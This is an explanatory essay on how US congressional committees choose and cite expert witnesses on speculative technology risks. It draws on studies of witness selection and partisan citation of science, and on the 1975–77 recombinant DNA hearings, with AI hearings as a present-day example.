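# How legislators find, select and cite expert testimony on speculative technological risks

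## How legislators hear from experts

A speculative risk is a possible technological harm with little or no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. Legislators faced one in the 1970s, when biologists began to splice genes from one organism into another, and they face several now in artificial intelligence (AI). Most risks that reach a legislature do have a record. If an engineer testifies that a type of bridge is safe, a member can ask how many have collapsed, and staff can look up the answer. A member who hears testimony that advanced AI could end in catastrophe has no such record to check.

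When members can't check a claim against figures, they have little to judge it by except the witness's credentials, manner, employer and standing among other experts. The choice of witness therefore matters more than it would in a hearing on bridges, where checking the figures tends to expose a poor choice. A committee that hears only calm experts, or only alarmed ones, may never learn that others disagree.

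Members of Congress were already complaining in 1963 about how they got scientific advice. George Miller, chairman of the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, said at a hearing that year, "We have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett said that for advice on a scientific programme, committees far too often relied on the scientists who had conceived it and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan research staff that works only for Congress, reports both remarks in *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Bartlett's complaint applies to most new technologies, because the people who understand a technology best in its early years are usually the people building it.

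### From the first memo to the printed transcript

Legislators hear from experts in public at hearings, which are formal committee sessions where invited or summoned witnesses give evidence and answer members' questions. The chair, who belongs to the party that controls the committee, picks the subject, and staff draft a memo. Under a Congressional Research Service checklist for Senate staff (2009), the memo covers the need for the hearing, possible witnesses, political considerations and the expected outcome, which may be a bill. Staff can therefore have an outcome in mind before any expert testifies.

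Committee staff next look for candidates in government agencies, universities, businesses and interest groups, and often interview them, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). People can testify only if a committee invites them. Committees generally seek a range of views, but may invite only people who share one. Staff do not publish the interviews, so readers of the hearing transcript cannot tell whom staff considered but did not invite.

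Both the majority and minority parties choose witnesses. The minority mostly does so through informal bargaining between the two staffs, but a House rule from a 1970 reform act also gives it a formal right to call witnesses. If most of the minority members on a committee ask the chair before a hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day. Minority members seldom use this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as a "backstop" and cites three uses, in 2004, 2005 and 2017. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

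Even when the minority has demanded a day of hearings, the chair sets the date and place, and the committee need not hear testimony outside the announced subject. The limit on subject could matter a lot for speculative risks, because a chair who announces a hearing on how agencies buy AI could treat testimony on whether AI endangers humanity as off topic.

House committee chairs must normally give a week's public notice of a hearing. Witnesses receive a formal letter of invitation and submit a written statement, at least a day ahead for Senate hearings. Experts give their full reasoning in this statement, because Senate committees seldom limit its length and witnesses only summarize it briefly when they speak.

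A hearing of 6 December 2023 shows how this looks in print. A House subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace took up President Biden's executive order on AI, and the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024) lists the five witnesses:

| Witness | Affiliation in the printed list | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Hammond | Foundation for American Innovation | none |
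| Daniel Ho | Stanford Law School | none |
| Kate Goodloe | BSA, The Software Alliance | none |
| Ross Nodurft | Alliance for Digital Innovation | none |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University | "(Minority Witness)" |

A reader can infer that the majority chose the four people without a label, but the list doesn't show how the bargaining went or who turned down an invitation. The label shows which party picked Chowdhury, but not whether other AI experts would agree with her or with the other four.

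All five witnesses stood and swore to tell the truth. Most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at hearings on legislation. An oath does little to hold a witness accountable for a forecast, since a witness who calls a catastrophe unlikely has stated no fact that anyone could later prove false. Mace then explained that a yellow light would come on after four minutes and a red one at five, when she said she would bang the gavel.

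Hammond used part of his five minutes to praise the order's attention to models that could help someone make biological or cyber weapons. He then warned that the order might slow the government's own use of AI through "excess focus on hypothetical harms". The weapons risks were hypothetical too, in that the disasters had not happened, so Hammond was distinguishing speculative risks that deserved attention from those that were a distraction. That distinction is hard to make, and five minutes leaves little time to defend it.

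Committees also decide the order in which witnesses speak. By custom, members of Congress go first, and senior officials often do too. Staff may place a celebrity where the press will notice, or put two experts in sequence so that one can answer the other. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) says a committee may arrange its outside witnesses in a way that "communicates the intent of the committee". Chowdhury spoke last of the five, which let her reply to everyone else.

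House members then question the witnesses in five-minute turns, usually alternating between the parties, and a committee can vote to give some members or staff up to an hour. Staff often draft the questions, according to the guide to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), and senators use them partly to build a public record of transcripts, written statements, committee reports, bills and floor speeches. A member may therefore already know what the witness will say and ask the question to get the answer into that record.

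Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. The printed volume comes later and usually includes written material as well, such as answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who never testified. Mace put a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce into the record of the December 2023 hearing, and a colleague added comments from the software company Workday, though neither organisation had a witness there. House committees generally print their transcripts too, although, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, no rule requires them to.

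Most of the cases in this history are American because of those volumes. AI Analytics' *GovInfo Congressional Hearings* counts roughly 46,000 published hearings, with searchable text, on the US government's publications site, though a volume can take a year or more to appear. The American records are the fullest, but other legislatures keep good ones too, and Britain's Parliament also prints written evidence from people who answer a committee's open call.

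### Disclosure and subpoenas

To judge a witness, members need to know who pays the witness. The House's Truth in Testimony rule, described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae. They must also list any federal grants or contracts and any payments from foreign governments that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months, with the amounts, if these relate to the subject of the hearing. Finally, they must declare whether they serve as a director, officer, adviser or other fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

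The list leaves out private money. A professor whose laboratory depends on a gift from an AI company does not have to report the gift under this rule, unless the professor also advises the company or holds a similar post there. This is a large gap for new technologies, because firms and private donors pay for much of the expertise.

Compliance has also been patchy. *Foreign influence*, Lytwynec's count for the Investigative Reporting Workshop, covers House disclosures from 2011 to 2018. Of the 7,772 forms that witnesses filed from 2015 on, 1,354 (about 17 per cent) were a version with no question about foreign funding. Lytwynec found no form online for another 94 witnesses from think tanks, and could not establish whether those forms were missing or just unposted. The figures are old and the House may have improved since, but they show that committees can hand out the wrong form for years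 while a disclosure rule is in force.

Most people accept an invitation to testify because it gives their views publicity. If someone refuses, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. Committees use subpoenas mainly in investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) found that the two chambers differ over who can authorise one. Most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking minority member, who leads the other party on the committee. In the Senate, the chair usually needs the ranking minority member's agreement.

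For a speculative risk, legislators' power to demand documents may be more useful than their power to summon witnesses. Most AI experts are willing to talk, but companies hold the unpublished test results that could support or undercut the experts' forecasts.

### Advice outside the hearing room

House committees may vote to close a hearing if the testimony would endanger national security. Senate committees still transcribe or record closed hearings unless they vote not to. Private expert briefings for legislators or their staff have no published official transcript, so historians learn of them only if someone who was there talks about them.

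Legislators also get advice from people who work in or around their offices. Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress place technologists on congressional staffs. Lobbyists provide information too, and sometimes draft legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for large AI companies have been circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of large-scale harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. Experts would have difficulty showing that a danger they cannot date or estimate is "imminent", so a legislator who adopted the draft would settle much of the argument about speculative risk without hearing it. The federation is not neutral, since it supplies lawmakers with its own policy proposals and wants Congress to have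 more technical staff, but readers can judge the clause by its wording.

Congress also has its own researchers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers members' questions, and its *Artificial Intelligence* directs them to a list of its specialists on the subject. CRS need not share an answer with anyone but the member who asked, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, so some of its advice never reaches the public record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 49 staff in its first year and was projected to have 175 in 2025. It also reports 32 published technology assessments and more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024.

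Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give "early indications" of a technology's probable good and bad effects. Its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director, who had no vote. The office could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or on the director's initiative after consulting the board. In its two decades of operation, its staff, with many outside contractors, wrote about 750 reports and papers, which laid out the issues for legislators but did not recommend particular policies.

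Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government. Critics had called the office slow and some of its reports biased, but their main argument in the final debate was that it duplicated work that GAO, the Congressional Research Service or the National Academies could do. Saving money can explain only part of the decision, since the office's budget that year was $21.3 million. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the office had about 200 staff in 1995, compared with 3,250 at GAO in 2019.

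The office's admirers tend to take the complaint about its speed too lightly. The problem would be worse for AI, because a long study could describe systems that companies had already replaced. Still, the usual alternative is a panel that staff put together in a few weeks.

Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, and members keep trying to bring it back. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final spending act left the money out. In October 2026 five House members from both parties introduced a bill to create a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. The Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) describes the proposed office as a source of independent advice on subjects from AI to fusion energy. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both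 chambers pass it first.

### Ten experts and a panel of three

An expert distribution is the full spread of answers that a defined group of experts gives to the same question. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability that some technology will cause a catastrophe by 2050, and their answers are 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The median is 5 per cent. Six of the ten experts say 5 per cent or less, and two say 40 per cent or more.

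Suppose a committee chooses three witnesses from a group of experts whose estimates of the probability of some harm range from 1 to 80 percent. If it picks the experts at 1, 40 and 80 percent, two of the three witnesses are very worried, and readers of the transcript would conclude that most experts are. If it picks those at 1, 2 and 5 percent, the transcript shows no such worry. If the parties share the choice, the majority might pick the experts at 1 and 3 percent and the minority the one at 80. Members would then hear "almost certainly not" argued against "very probably", and nothing from the four experts between 5 and 20 percent. The panel would follow the custom of hearing both sides but still misrepresent the range of opinion in the field.

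A committee can leave out the most worried experts without anyone intending it. If it picks three witnesses at random from ten experts, there are 120 possible panels. Of these, 56 (47 per cent) include neither of the two most worried experts, and only 8 include both.

Witnesses at a hearing give reasons, which a list of percentages lacks, and members can question those reasons. The expert at 80 percent may also be right and the other nine wrong, because a distribution records what experts believe and there are no past cases to score them against. The answers also depend on who counts as an expert. Ten people who build a technology might give quite different answers from ten who study its harms, so "most experts think" means little until someone has said which experts.

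## What large studies of congressional witnesses and citations show

A committee can end up with an unrepresentative panel by chance, so researchers need data on many witnesses to see whether committees choose them in a consistent way. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings of House, Senate and joint committees from 1960 to 2018. Their later book, *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), uses nearly the same data (731,810 witnesses at 74,077 hearings, starting in 1961).

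### Sorting witnesses by employer

Ban and colleagues classified witnesses by the organisation they came from. They compiled about a million organisation names from lobbying disclosures, the employers of political donors, lists of federal agencies, a directory of groups active in Washington and a list of foreign governments. They assigned each name one of 18 types, then matched witnesses to the list, partly by program and partly by hand. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. Of the rest, 25 per cent were federal officials (labelled "bureaucrats" in the study), 11 per cent came from state and local governments, 9 per cent from corporations, and 8 per cent from think tanks and universities, counted as one type.

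The researchers wanted to record ideology too, but had no sound way to do it. The usual method infers a group's views from its political donations, and many groups make none. The omission is reasonable, but it limits how useful the data are for studying testimony on speculative risks. Two MIT professors, one who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who finds the idea absurd, would look identical in this dataset, so it cannot show whether a witness's views were near the middle of expert opinion or far to one side. Finding that out would require a survey of the field from around the time of the hearing.

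The number of witnesses peaked in the 1970s, at 29,665 in the House in the two-year Congress that began in 1977 and 17,027 in the Senate in the one that began in 1973. By the end of the data it had fallen to about a fifth of the peak, though the last two years are incomplete. The authors suggest that subcommittees explain part of the decline, because a 1974 reform increased their number and a 1995 reform reduced it. Federal officials were the largest group throughout. The share from think tanks and universities rose gradually, while the shares from membership associations and local governments fell.

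Committees also differ in the witnesses they hear. Officials dominate at House Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Veterans' Affairs, while businesses have a larger presence at Agriculture, Banking, Small Business, and Energy and Commerce. The choice of committee therefore partly determines who will testify about a new technology. An AI hearing at Armed Services will probably include more witnesses from the Pentagon, and one at Energy and Commerce more from companies.

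### Learning or display

Political scientists disagree about why committees hold hearings. One account is that committees want to learn. Gilligan and Krehbiel's *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987) starts from the premise that finding out what a policy would do takes effort. A legislature can save effort if a few members specialise in a subject and inform the others. Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) developed this into a general theory of Congress, against the common view that Congress is organised mainly to let members trade favours.

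Committee members seldom look persuaded by what they hear, but Diermeier and Feddersen argue in *Information and Congressional Hearings* that the audience may instead be the floor, meaning the whole chamber that will vote on the committee's bill. They argue that a hearing can inform the floor even when the committee has made up its mind or holds extreme views, as long as hearings take resources to hold and have some real content. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) offers some laboratory support for the idea that biased committees can be useful. In its experiment, participants who played biased committee members still improved the legislature's decisions.

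The rival account is that committees hold hearings to display a position they already hold. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* (Park, 2017) includes this motive in a model of witness selection. In the model, committee members can gain politically by posturing, which they do by inviting an advocate to testify.

The two accounts predict different witness lists. If a committee wants to learn, it should call people who know things it does not, mostly before it has a bill to defend, and with little regard for which party they work for. If it wants to display a position, it should call people who will endorse that position and be reluctant to give a platform to officials who serve a president of the other party. Diermeier and Feddersen's version is harder to test, because a committee trying to inform the floor might well wait until it has a bill and then call the bill's supporters.

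Ban and colleagues think both motives matter and ask when each one is stronger. They expect committees to seek expert analysis when the chair has not yet taken a position, when the majority party also holds the White House, and when party leaders have left committees enough staff and in-house expertise to search for good witnesses.

### Measuring analytical testimony

Testing this required a way to identify which witnesses supply analysis. The definition came from Kevin Esterling, a political scientist who studies how committees use expertise. He considers testimony "analytical" to the extent that it makes falsifiable statements about a policy, meaning ones that evidence could show to be wrong. Anecdotes and personal experience do not count, although Esterling accepts that politicians need them to understand their constituents. His 2004 book *The Political Economy of Expertise* is one of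 several studies that found that legislators look for falsifiable information when they make laws.

In a 2011 article on health policy hearings, Esterling divided falsifiable statements into two kinds, which Ban, Park and You explain in a follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats in Congress*. A statement is "evidence-based" if someone has already researched the claim, and "analytical" in a narrower sense if nobody has researched it yet but evidence could refute it. Ban and colleagues count both kinds together. This does little harm on most subjects, but most of the important claims about a speculative risk are untested, so the combined count hides the difference a legislator would most want to know about.

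The 2022 article measured what share of each witness's words in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 came from a list of 134 keyword stems, including "data", "cost", "estim" and "percent". Federal officials and people from think tanks and universities had the highest shares. Citizens with no affiliation and representatives of religious bodies had the lowest. The gap between federal officials and unaffiliated citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 extra keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words.

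To check the measure, two trained students compared pairs of paragraphs and picked the more analytical one. Their judgements correlated with the keyword shares at 0.6, which is respectable for a word count, but some results can still be odd. For example, one of the highest-scoring statements in the transcripts, "It would increase confidence, lower expected tax rates, and lower real interest rates," contains only forecasts and no evidence for them.

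The list also contains the stems of "risk", "predict", "probable" and "plausible". If a witness said, "There is a 20 percent probability that this technology will cause a catastrophe," four of the thirteen words would be on the list ("percent", "probability", "technology" and "cause"), enough to put the sentence in the top of the five bands used for the check. A witness who answered "Nobody knows" would score zero. So the measure reflects something about how witnesses talk, but on a subject without data it can't separate a well-founded estimate from a guess.

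The follow-up paper has a better measure. Online workers made 43,000 comparisons between pairs of statements, and statistical models trained on the results scored all the testimony from 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.81 with human judgements on statements not used in training.

The new scores also cast some doubt on the claim that officials supply the most analytical testimony, on which much of the 2022 argument rests. In legislative hearings, officials averaged 34.5 and all other witnesses averaged 37.9, so the group that ranked first in the keyword count is below average here. These are raw averages, and officials speak longer, which tends to lower the score. But by the paper's own estimates, length would explain only a little over a third of the gap.

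### When committees call which witnesses

The main tests use about 31,000 legislative hearings in the House, a category that excludes oversight and investigations. Some consider a specific bill and others explore a subject without one. The table gives Ban and colleagues' estimates, in percentage points of the witness list, with other features of the hearing held constant. Divided government means the House majority and the president belong to different parties.

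| Witnesses from | Average share (%) | Change if there is a bill | Change under divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 34.8 | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| Think tanks and universities | 9.3 | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Corporations | 8.1 | −1.6 | no clear change |
| Membership associations | 7.8 | +3.1 | no clear change |
| Congress itself | 7.7 | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Trade associations | 5.7 | +1.9 | no clear change |
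| Labour unions | 2.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

The figures for bills mostly fit the idea that committees gather information early and build support later. Once there is a bill, the shares of witnesses who are officials and researchers each fall by about a fifth, while groups whose members the bill would affect make up a larger share. Hearings on bills also have about two more witnesses, from a wider mix of types. The paper suggests that committees use these groups to find out who will support or oppose the bill, which is also a kind of learning, but more about politics than policy.

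This reasoning explains the corporate share less well. New laws affect corporations as much as unions, so the corporate share should rise when a bill appears, but it falls. The effects are also modest. An average hearing has about ten witnesses, so a drop of 7.6 percentage points amounts to less than one official, and a drop of 1.9 points to about a fifth of one professor. Exploratory hearings therefore include somewhat more testimony from researchers than hearings on bills, but the panels are not very different.

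Divided government is a sharper test of whether committees call witnesses only to learn, because executive-branch officials know just as much whichever party runs the House. Committees call fewer of these officials when government is divided, with a drop of about 2.9 points on issues that the president stressed in State of the Union speeches and 1.3 points on other issues. This suggests that committees also care about display, or at least are reluctant to let the other side make its case. But they replace the officials partly with academics, think-tank staff and people from Congress's own research agencies, whom they would have less reason to choose if they cared only about display.

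A committee that sincerely wants to learn might also call fewer officials under divided government if officials hold back when the other party is asking. Ban and colleagues' follow-up paper makes this explanation more plausible. It finds that the officials who do testify under divided government give less analysis. Their analysis scores are about 3 per cent lower in legislative hearings and 5 per cent lower in oversight hearings, and the drop in oversight hearings reaches 7 to 9 per cent when Republicans control the House. Other witnesses show little change. Political appointees and career staff do not differ much, so the effect doesn't seem to come only from people who owe their jobs to the president. The effect is small and probably can't account for the whole drop in invitations, but it makes that drop weaker evidence for display than it first appears.

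A hearing can be both informative and confrontational. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge how informative and how confrontational exchanges between members and witnesses were. Members of the president's party were gentler with witnesses but drew out as much information as members of the other party.

The study used the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment to test its point about resources. It compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the others. Before the closure, researchers made up about 7.3 per cent of witnesses. Afterwards, their share in the two committees fell, relative to the rest, by 4.6 percentage points in the 1995–96 Congress, 1.7 points in the next and 3.7 points in the one after. Even the smallest of these is a drop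 of about 24 per cent.

Ban and colleagues suggest that committees called fewer outside experts after the closure, rather than more, because they had needed the office's staff to find and vet scientists, and because Congress cut committee staff in the same year. This is plausible, and it matters for new technologies, where it takes some expertise to know whom to ask. Still, the comparison rests on two committees, and anything else that affected those two in 1995 would look like an effect of the closure.

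All of these results come from lists of witnesses who appeared. If a committee hears fewer officials, the lists don't show whether the chair left them out or the agency was slow to offer them. Like the printed transcripts, the lists omit private conversations and anyone whom staff considered and passed over. A committee that learned what it needed in private briefings and then held a hearing for show would look the same in this data as one that never tried to learn.

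In *How Congress Gathers Information*, a summary for general readers, Ban, Park and You (2025) write that legislators choose witnesses who "align with their legislative goals". That may well be true, but it goes a little further than their data, which record witnesses' employers. They infer the alignment from which employers appear when.

The book by Ban and colleagues opens with a case that shows how much the choice of witnesses can matter, even when the chair wants facts. On 3 March 2020 a Senate committee held a hearing on the new coronavirus. Its chairman, Lamar Alexander, said the goal was "accurate information" and described the witnesses' credentials in detail. He also told the hearing that most people in the United States were at low risk. All four witnesses were senior federal health officials. Alexander and the president were both Republicans, and Ban and colleagues expect committees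 to rely on officials when the chair and the president share a party. The panel was close to ideal by the standards of the 2022 study. But no scientist from outside the government testified, so if outside experts were more worried than the officials, the committee did not hear it from them.

The book also finds that witnesses give more analysis when more members attend and speak, and less when the committee is more polarised. For a chair who wants more analysis from a hearing on an uncertain technology, getting colleagues to attend might therefore help as much as finding a better witness.

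### Which research each party cites

Research reaches the record through citations as well as witnesses. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, 2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents, which were committee reports from 1995 on and hearing records from 2001 on. They added 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, and matched the 424,199 scientific references in the whole collection to a database of publications.

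Both parties cite science more than they used to. The share of documents with at least one scientific reference rose from under 20 per cent in 1995 to over 35 per cent in 2020. But documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. Committees that passed from Republican to Democratic control produced on average 196 more citations in the next two-year term. This last comparison is the most convincing of the three because it follows the same committee before and after the change.

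Much of what Furnas and colleagues measured may be the reading habits of the witnesses each majority invites, rather than those of legislators. The hearing records consist mostly of transcripts and witnesses' written statements, and the party gap was widest in those records. Furnas and colleagues used witness data from Ban and colleagues to check whether Republicans simply call fewer researchers and more witnesses of other kinds, and in a preliminary analysis they found no sign of it. If that holds up, the difference lies within witness types, with professors or lobbyists called by Democrats citing more papers than those called by Republicans, and data on witnesses' employers alone would not show it.

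The parties also tend to cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties. That figure overstates the divide, because most papers were cited only once and so could not appear in both. Randomly shuffling the party labels, while keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party fixed, showed that the overlap would be 12 to 13 per cent if party made no difference. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, both parties had cited 31 per cent, against an expected 59 per cent.

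The parties work on different subjects, which explains part of the gap, but it persisted even between documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while a right-leaning one cited papers almost entirely on jobs. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. Even if each think tank described its papers accurately, someone who read only one of the documents would have seen only part of the evidence.

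Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around government, such as congressional staff, agency officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96 per cent trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 per cent trusted them completely. Among Republicans, the figures were 64 and 10 per cent. Distrust could explain some of the gap in citations. Furnas and colleagues note that the gap could also arise because scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that interest Democrats, leaving Republicans with less to cite. They looked for signs that grandstanding was responsible and found none. The study counts only scientific papers, so it doesn't show that Republicans use less evidence overall.

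*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, examines papers with at least two citations in congressional or think-tank documents. Both sides had cited 6.7 per cent of them, about half the 14.1 per cent expected if party made no difference. The rate was also about half the expected level in economics and energy, but only 20 to 25 per cent of it in computer science, the field closest to AI. The data do not extend past 2021, so they do not cover the recent surge of interest in AI, but they suggest that the two parties were citing little of the same computing research when it began.

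Papers that both parties cited also tended to be older, and fewer of them were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Furnas and Wang think this is because both parties take up research once evidence has accumulated. AI researchers publish much of their work first as preprints, and a legislature may have to decide on a speculative risk before there is an established body of evidence for both parties to cite.

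## Recombinant DNA, 1975-1978

Congress had to decide what to do about recombinant DNA while evidence on its dangers was still coming in, and some of the most influential evidence arrived by letter and telephone. Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA at specific points with restriction enzymes and put the joined molecule into a living cell that would copy it. The cell was usually *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Scientists feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease. In a case study of the period, Katja Grace gives cancer-causing gut bacteria as a prominent example.

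The scientists doing this research were the first to warn of its risks. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford to object to Berg's planned experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers called for a worldwide pause in certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Fredrickson directed and which paid for most of the American research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

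Legislators were dealing with experts who had warned the public about their own research but also wanted to continue it. The warning was easy to believe because it went against the scientists' interests. When many of them later said they had worried too much, legislators had more reason for doubt, because the reassurance served those interests. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy lies less in its rules than in its approach, in which scientists keep the public's trust by governing themselves. Congress had to decide whether self-governance was enough.

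### Two witnesses from one corridor

Senator Edward Kennedy held the first hearing in April 1975, two months after Asilomar, and heard four witnesses. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and the biologist Donald Brown opposed legal limits on the research. Cohen had worked out with Herbert Boyer how to clone DNA in bacteria. Halsted Holman, who chaired Stanford's department of medicine, and Willard Gaylin, from an ethics institute in New York State, wanted more public control.

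It is unusually clear how two of these people, Cohen and Holman, came to be at the hearing. In *Science, Biotechnology, and Recombinant DNA* (2009), a volume of interviews he gave in 1995, Cohen describes Larry Horowitz, a young medical graduate who was one of Kennedy's main aides. Horowitz had spent time at Stanford studying health care, in an office next door to Holman's and across the corridor from Cohen's laboratory. The three men argued about science policy for many hours. When Kennedy and Horowitz decided to hold a hearing, they invited both Cohen and Holman.

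This way of finding witnesses had some merit. Horowitz knew what each man thought and that each could defend it, which is more than most staff learn from a telephone interview. But it limited the opinions the subcommittee heard to those of one aide's acquaintances. Cohen and Holman also discussed their statements beforehand, and each tried to get the other to soften his position.

Kennedy surprised Cohen once, by asking whether any material was unaccounted for. Horowitz had heard while at Stanford that someone had taken plasmid DNA from a colleague's refrigerator. (A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another and that researchers use to carry genes.) Cohen, who knew of the incident only second-hand, gave what he calls an awkward answer. He remembers telling Kennedy that he knew of no violation of the NIH guidelines, but NIH did not issue them until the following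 year, so he probably misremembers parts of the exchange.

The most important disagreement was about the burden of proof. Cohen and Brown held that the law should not restrict research on the basis of conjecture. In 1975 both sides had only conjecture, and under that rule Congress could not act on a speculative risk until someone had been hurt or had run the right experiment. Holman wanted the public to have a say in the scientific merit of a line of research as well as its safety. Cohen thought Kennedy was more receptive to Holman's side.

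Around the time of the hearing, Horowitz also asked Cohen to explain the science at a seminar in the Senate. A few senators attended briefly, but most of the audience were legislative aides.

### The hearings of spring 1977

The NIH guidelines bound only federally funded researchers. A drug company could ignore them, and this gap, more than any new finding about danger, put legislation on the agenda in 1977. In his *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977), Fredrickson told Kennedy's subcommittee on 6 April that a committee of federal agencies had reviewed existing statutes and found that none, alone or combined, would clearly cover all uses of the technique. The committee recommended a new law requiring laboratories to register their projects and hold licences.

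The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills introduced in Congress between 1976 and 1979, and the usual figure for the whole episode is about sixteen. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and mildest, which would have overridden local rules with temporary federal ones. Kennedy's later bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Many scientists disliked any such control, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, voiced their fears at the Senate hearing in April.

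The committees drew on some of the same people. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, had helped raise the original alarm in 1973. On 7 March 1977 she spoke at a National Academy of Sciences public forum. The following week a House health subcommittee under Paul Rogers held three days of hearings, which the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce printed as *Recombinant DNA research act of 1977* (1977). Rogers (1977) wrote to thank her for preparing her testimony "on such short notice". On 29 March she testified first at another set of House hearings, where her Academy talk went into the record.

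Ray Thornton, a Democrat from Arkansas, chaired those hearings. They were the longest of the period, continuing on and off until 8 September, and the House Committee on Science and Technology's printed record of them runs to 1,293 pages. Thornton was studying science policy in general and had no bill of his own to defend. The table groups witnesses from the five March and April sessions by field. Their posts come from the printed list in the committee's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

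| Field | Witness | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and biochemistry | Maxine Singer | National Cancer Institute |
| | George Wald | Professor, Harvard |
| | Ethan Signer | Professor, MIT |
| | William Whelan | Department chairman, University of Miami; chairman, Committee on Genetic Experimentation |
| | George Pieczenik | Rutgers |
| Microbiology | Roy Curtiss | Professor, University of Alabama |
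| | Daniel Nathans | Professor, Johns Hopkins |
| | David Baltimore | Professor, MIT |
| Cancer research | Liebe Cavalieri | Researcher, Sloan-Kettering Institute |
| Medicine and infectious disease | Robert Ryan | Mayo Medical School |
| | Patricia Charache | Johns Hopkins Hospital |
| | Samuel Formal | Chief of bacterial diseases, Walter Reed Army Institute of Research |
| Laboratory safety | Emmett Barkley | Director of research safety, National Cancer Institute |
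| Agriculture | Charles Lewis | Agricultural Research Service |
| Research funding and oversight | Donald Fredrickson | Director, NIH |
| Industry | Ronald Cape | President, Cetus |
| | Irving Johnson | Vice president of research, Lilly Research Laboratories |
| | John Adams | Vice president, Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association |

Ten of the eighteen witnesses came from universities, medical schools and research institutes, a far larger share than Ban and colleagues found at House hearings in general. Five worked for the federal government and three for industry. This mix is consistent with the view that committees seek information when they have no bill to consider.

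At least three of the eighteen were critics of the research. Cavalieri had published a magazine article called "New strains of life—or death" the year before, Wald was one of the most prominent opponents in the country, and Signer sided with them. Thornton's subcommittee therefore heard dissent from people with good credentials. It invited Cavalieri to discuss the overall risks and Baltimore, who had publicly defended the NIH guidelines, to summarise the debate, each for about ten minutes. Baltimore is last on the printed list for that day.

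None of the eighteen held a post in ecology, which was a gap because one of the critics' main arguments was ecological. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, argued that researchers were making new living things whose evolution nobody could predict, and that a mistake might be impossible to reverse. Microbiologists could say a good deal about whether a strain would survive in the gut, but less about Sinsheimer's concerns.

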